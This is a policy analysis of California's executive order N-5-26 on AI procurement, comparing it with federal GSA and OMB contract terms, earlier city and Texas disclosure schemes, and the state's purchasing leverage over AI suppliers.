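Suppose a company sells both governments a language-model tool that reads résumés and decides which applicants meet a job's minimum requirements. The company tests it on 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. The tool rejects 80 of the men and 160 of the women, mainly because it ignores work done before a career break, and more of the women than the men have taken one.

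The company considers three changes.

| Change | Qualified men rejected | Qualified women rejected | California's likely view | Federal buyer's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 160 | Harmful bias | Inaccurate |
| Count work before a career break | 60 | 70 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Lower the passing score for everyone | 40 | 80 | Depends on how it measures bias | Probably acceptable if the agency knows |
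| Lower the passing score for women only | 80 | 80 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

**Counting the earlier work** should satisfy both buyers, because the tool then makes fewer mistakes about both men and women. A federal official might still object that the company found the problem by comparing the sexes. Trump's order treats the idea of unconscious bias as part of DEI, so the official might see the comparison as ideological.

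That seems unlikely here, because the test made the tool more accurate and OMB lets agencies ask for bias test results. But OMB's example of such a test compares answers on political topics, so the guidance doesn't clearly protect tests that compare men and women.

**Lowering the passing score for everyone** treats all applicants alike, but it would also pass more unqualified people. A federal agency could reasonably accept that trade-off, especially if it chose the score itself. California's view would depend on how it measures bias, which it hasn't published. The gap between the rejection rates for qualified women and qualified men falls from eight percentage points to four, but the tool still rejects qualified women twice as often.

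**Lowering the cutoff only for women** makes the error rates equal, but neither government should accept it because both already have laws against it. Trump's order counts discrimination by sex as a form of DEI. Federal civil rights law has banned different cutoff scores for men and women on employment tests since 1991, and California's constitution has banned preferences by sex in public employment since 1996.

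The buyers could disagree more about AI that writes or draws. Suppose a company's image generator produces 100 pictures of engineers for a recruitment campaign, and 97 show men. California might consider that harmful bias. If the company added a hidden instruction to show equal numbers of men and women, a federal buyer could object, because Trump's definition of DEI includes manipulating "racial or sexual representation". OMB tells agencies to apply its guidance to image tools too, where practicable.

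The company could solve this by making the instruction a visible setting that each customer controls, since Trump's order allows judgments that users request or can readily see. The two governments' requirements would conflict only if California required the instruction in every version of the product, including the federal one. Part 1 is broad enough to allow such a requirement, though it seems unlikely.

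More immediately, a company can't know in advance whether it will pass. GSA can test a model with its own benchmarks, and the June draft would have required GSA to reveal them only if it took action against a company over bias. California has not yet defined "harmful bias".

### Surveillance and "any lawful" use

GSA's March draft had the broadest terms on use. It would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a company's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing a task on the basis of the company's own discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of the Pentagon's similar demand to Anthropic.

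GSA removed both terms in June. The new license covered only the work defined in the contract and the product's commercially available features, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Will's account of the October changes doesn't mention a return to the broader license, so the narrower one probably remains. However, the final clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, as Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains.

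Even a company that had accepted the March terms could have certified to California under Part 1 that it had safeguards against unlawful surveillance, because the federal license would, on paper, have covered only lawful purposes.

People disagree about which surveillance is lawful. Suppose a federal agency buys phone location records from a data broker and uses the company's model to work out who attended a protest. The agency's lawyers believe it doesn't need a warrant, and no court has ruled on the question. Under the March terms, the company could not have made the model refuse solely because company policy banned tracking protesters.

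If the company had told California that it never lets customers track protesters, that statement would have become false. It could truthfully have said that it requires customers to obey the law and bans such tracking wherever its contracts allow. That safeguard is much weaker, but Part 1 sets no minimum standard.

A company can make a firm promise more easily under the narrower license, because it can refuse to include surveillance in the work it agrees to do. But it would still have trouble checking how an agency used the product. AI companies often look for misuse by having staff review suspicious conversations, but both GSA drafts restricted human access to government data. A company should therefore not promise California that its staff watch for misuse by every customer. It could use automated checks for federal agencies, if the contract allowed them, and tell California about the difference.

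Military and intelligence contracts are harder to predict, because OMB's guidance doesn't cover national security systems and the Pentagon negotiates its own terms. A company that agreed to allow "all lawful uses" in such a contract would need to word its California certification as carefully as if it had signed GSA's March draft.

### Have the law firms found a real conflict?

Akin Gump warns that N-5-26 puts AI suppliers "in the crosshairs of competing federal and state AI regimes". It expects they may soon have to explain their safeguards to California while federal purchasing practices push in the opposite direction. It also notes that both governments had acted mainly through executive orders and recommendations. That is less true of the federal government now that GSA's clause is in force.

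Morgan Lewis thinks California's requirements could act as "de facto regulatory obligations" for companies that want state contracts. Wiley's earlier alert, *California’s AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*, describes the state's process as "distinct from federal requirements". Both may prove right, but state and federal requirements can differ and create extra paperwork without contradicting each other.

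The wording of Part 1 supports a less alarming view, because companies would explain their own safeguards and would not have to meet a set standard. Trump told OMB to give suppliers latitude and to let them be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as evaluations and the model's standing instructions. A company could therefore send both governments nearly the same file, containing its use policy, model card, bias test results and an explanation of what it changed after the tests.

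Giving each buyer a different explanation would be risky. OMB told agencies to identify their requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which would make it easier to act against a company that broke them. If a company told California that it adjusts its model's answers for fairness but told a federal agency that it does not, each government could use what the company told the other as evidence of a false statement.

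The less alarming view is currently more convincing, because the most serious conflicts depend on California rules that don't exist. It would be much less convincing if DGS and CDT recommended a certification that none of the models a company sells displays harmful bias, and the governor adopted it.

Small companies may struggle to satisfy even one of the buyers. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and depends on an AI developer whose terms it can't negotiate. Under the March draft, the company would have been vouching for the developer's compliance with the whole clause.

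GSA has since made this easier. Contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, and they need to pass the clause's duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. OMB also tells agencies to consider that resellers may have less information than developers. DGS and CDT could make the same allowance for resellers in a California certification, so a small company would have to vouch only for what it could check.

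## Was the order the first of its kind, and can a state's purchases change the AI industry?

Before Newsom signed N-5-26, federal agencies, a coalition of cities and the state of Texas had all tried to make AI companies explain their safeguards when selling to a government. The order's review of federal supply-chain risk designations seems to be new. California probably spends too little on AI to change how the largest companies behave, but it could influence smaller ones that sell mainly to governments.

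### Three earlier schemes

In September 2024, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* told federal agencies what to put in contracts for general-purpose generative AI. Suppliers had to use best practices to stop their systems from producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, the two examples Newsom later gave in Part 1. They also had to try to filter known material of both kinds out of their training data. Realistic AI-made images, video and audio needed a watermark or similar mark identifying the model.

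These terms were firmer than anything in N-5-26, but the Trump administration replaced the guidance on April 3, 2025. For most new contracts, the terms had applied only if an agency invited bids on or after March 23, 11 days earlier. The new version, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), has no terms on illegal content or watermarks.

Newsom's complaint that Washington was dismantling contracting standards is therefore partly right. But the 2025 guidance still tells agencies to consider risks to civil rights and civil liberties. It also requires contracts to let agencies regularly test a product on data that the supplier should not be able to see, a requirement more demanding than anything in Part 1.

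**The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.** San José found that companies were reluctant to explain how their products used data, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. In November 2023 the city brought together about 50 public agencies with the same problem. They formed the GovAI Coalition, which is unrelated to the research institute GovAI, and in March 2024 published the FactSheet, a form for suppliers to fill in.

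The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks what data a company trained its system on, whether it obtained the data legally and how well the system performs. It also asks "What biases does the tool exhibit", a question a company can answer honestly. The coalition published standard contract clauses as well.

Texas's law on government AI, *S.B. No. 1964*, took effect on September 1, 2025, seven months before Newsom signed N-5-26. Its strictest rules cover systems designed to make, or largely determine, decisions about people's access to government services. A state agency or supplier that deploys such a system must assess its limitations and the risk of unlawful discrimination.

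If the attorney general finds that a supplier has broken the law, the supplier gets 30 days to respond or fix the problem, then another 30 days after a second notice. After that, the agency may cancel the contract. A supplier that loses more than one contract this way can be barred from state work. Unlike the ban Newsom proposed in Part 3, the Texas ban doesn't require a court ruling first, but it covers only violations of this law.

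By May 2026, Texas had adopted a code of ethics and minimum standards, and had published a standard notice for AI systems that the public uses, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* (2026). It is unclear whether the state has canceled any contracts under the law.

### What was new in N-5-26

| | N-5-26 | Federal guidance, 2024 | GovAI FactSheet | Texas law |
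|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Possible certification | Required terms for general-purpose GenAI | Asks if training data was legally obtained | No specific terms |
| Bias | Possible certification | Agencies should have suppliers identify biases | Supplier describes known biases | Assessment of unlawful discrimination |
| Speech, voting and detention | Possible certification | No specific terms | No questions | Public can report violations of constitutional rights |
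| Supplier falls short | Undecided | Depends on the contract | Buyer decides | Agency may cancel; repeat violators face a ban |

The civil liberties part of the certification is partly new, because none of the other three schemes has companies explain how they protect free speech or voting. Part 1 also covers a company's technologies in general, while the others mostly concern the product a government is buying. This breadth makes Part 1 hard to answer and riskier to defend in court.

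Part 2 has the strongest claim to being the first of its kind, since none of the three schemes has a state official review a federal blacklisting. States had little reason to set up such a review before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

Governor Newsom also called the watermarking guidance the first of its kind nationwide. It may be the first that a state has ordered for its own images and video, although federal agencies had already been told to require marks from AI suppliers. The governor's office uses the phrase freely. In 2026 it also applied it to the discount on Claude and to Newsom's order on AI and jobs.

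### How a large buyer could change an industry

Newsom's recital about shaping markets depends on three steps: a large buyer sets its terms, suppliers apply them to every customer because separate versions cost more, and other buyers then copy the terms.

The second step works for only some requirements. If California required an AI developer to remove intimate images from its training data, the developer would have to train a separate model to limit the change to California, so it would probably make the change for everyone. If California wanted a chatbot to delete conversations after 90 days, the company could change one setting for California alone. The written explanation of safeguards that Part 1 describes is even easier to produce for a single customer.

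Ropes & Gray expects companies to adopt California's requirements everywhere, as it says they did with privacy law, but a purchasing rule is easier to avoid. Privacy laws can apply to a company because it has customers in California, and few large companies can avoid having customers there. A purchasing rule affects only companies that want the state's business, and Ropes & Gray notes that not all of California's AI companies do.

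A commentary in Bloomberg Government goes much further, predicting that the standards would begin "gating access to the fourth largest economy in the world" on July 28. That confuses California's economy with its government's purchases, since a company that refused to certify could still sell to every household and private business in the state.

### How much does California spend?

Pillsbury calls California one of the world's largest buyers of technology services but gives no figure. No recent total for the state's technology or AI spending seems to be available. The figures below overlap and cover different years, so they can't be added together.

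| What the figure covers | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| State IT, excluding higher education | 2012–13 | $2.2 billion |
| IT services bought by the ten biggest spenders | 2022–23 | $1.13 billion |
| IT goods | 2023–24 | $157 million |
| CDT's own budget | 2025–26 | $797 million |

The first figure comes from the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Information Technology Procurement and Implementation Overview* (2014), and the others come from Industry Insider's *Tracking the Spend*, Government Technology, and the California state budget's *Department of Technology* page.

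Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. If California's technology spending has doubled since 2012–13, it is now $4.4 billion. If all of that went to Alphabet, it would make up about 1.3% of the company's revenue. But the state divides the money among many suppliers and spends much of it on things like telephone services and data centers.

Spending on AI alone is probably far smaller. The state had 247,070 employees, according to the California Department of Technology's *Statewide Information Technology Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026). Giving each of them Poppy at $8 a month would cost about $24 million a year. AI inside larger systems, such as fraud detection, would add to that.

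Anthropic didn't drop its last two restrictions even though its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Federal buyers also softened their standard AI clause after companies objected. California's agreement with OpenAI also suggests limited leverage, since the state got the same terms that OpenAI had offered every other state.

California has more influence over companies that make software mainly for governments, such as systems for benefits, parole or permits, than over the largest AI developers. A contract too small to matter to Google could decide whether a twelve-person firm survives. Government systems like these also affect people's rights more directly than most office software does, so influencing the companies that make them could be worthwhile even if the state never influences the largest developers.

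### What companies told the cities

The FactSheet is the best available test of whether public buyers can get AI companies to disclose more by asking together. The third step, copying, went very well. The GovAI Coalition had more than 150 member agencies by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and over 850 by August 2025, by its own count.

The answers were much less impressive. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who worked for suppliers or public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 for how much useful information they contained.

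Companies did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. But 22 got the lowest score on training data. One company wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 forms gave no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without a number.

Many companies treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. Some feared that competitors would read their answers. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what was in its training data.

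Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation with a supplier but not for judging a product. Their findings are more credible because they worked with the coalition's leaders, who had no obvious reason to want a poor result. But the study did not compare companies before and after they filled in the form, so it can't show whether any changed their products.

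Companies might give better answers in a California certification because they could be liable for false ones, though the risk of liability could also make their answers vaguer. The study suggests that the state should ask for specific numbers and test conditions and reject forms that omit them. Someone would have to read the forms. StateScoop reports that this year's state budget includes $560,000 to help procurement staff with both generative AI purchases and wider modernization.

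### Did the order cause a rush of AI purchases?

NationGraph counted nine AI-related requests for proposals in the 30 days to August 27, 2026, but these are poor evidence that the order has affected the market, because the buyers NationGraph names are local bodies outside the order. The rise began in the last week of July, but this timing is also weak evidence, because public bodies usually take weeks or months to prepare a request for proposals and had probably started most of these before the July 28 deadline.

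NationGraph compares the nine requests with an average of 2.8 a month over the previous year, which makes the rise look more unusual than it was. Requests evidently come in clusters. If they arrived independently at that rate, nine or more would appear in only about one month in 400, and the 17 requests of July 2025 would be practically impossible. The average also leaves out July 2025, which would have raised it.

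NationGraph attributes the 2025 peak largely to educational institutions and a pension fund's investment project, and says the 2026 buyers are different. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't connect the new buyers to the order. Both peaks came soon after July 1, when many public bodies in California start a new budget year, and this timing explains the 2026 peak at least as plausibly as the order does.

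NationGraph also points out that Colorado had three requests in the same period, Texas two and Virginia one. California has many more people and local governments than any of them, so it would normally have more requests. Even a real increase would show only that governments were buying more AI. Showing that the order had changed the industry would require finding companies that altered their products or policies because of it.

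### Would certifications favor large companies?

Pillsbury warns that new requirements could create barriers to entry. The main reason is that much of a certification's cost doesn't depend on the contract's size. If testing, legal advice and staff time cost $30,000, that is 12.5% of a $240,000 chatbot contract but only about 0.1% of a $24 million one. A large company probably also has lawyers and test results already, while a small one may have to pay for both.

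Pillsbury and Ropes & Gray both reply that a certification can help a little-known company prove itself. It could also spread the cost, since the small firm would pay $3,000 per bid if it used the same certification for ten bids. This works only if other buyers accept California's form, and a different form in every state would make the problem worse.

Small suppliers seem to have mixed feelings about sharing information. In the FactSheet study, a supplier who appears to run a one-person company welcomed "any exposure, especially for small companies", and said that sharing more led to better opportunities with governments. But the supplier also worried that a competitor could get the company's answers through a public records request.

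Texas deals with that worry by keeping suppliers' assessments confidential. California could do the same for technical details, but that would make it harder for the public to check what companies had promised. A better compromise would be to publish test results and policies while protecting details such as the instructions a company writes for its model.

DGS and CDT could also reduce the work for suppliers. Under the 2024 federal guidance, agencies were to ask for more information when the risk was higher, and to consider whether a supplier had developed the AI or was only deploying it. Some suppliers in the FactSheet study suggested standard answers for widely used models. If a large developer filed one statement about its model with the state, a twelve-person firm could refer to that statement and spend its time testing the chatbot it built.
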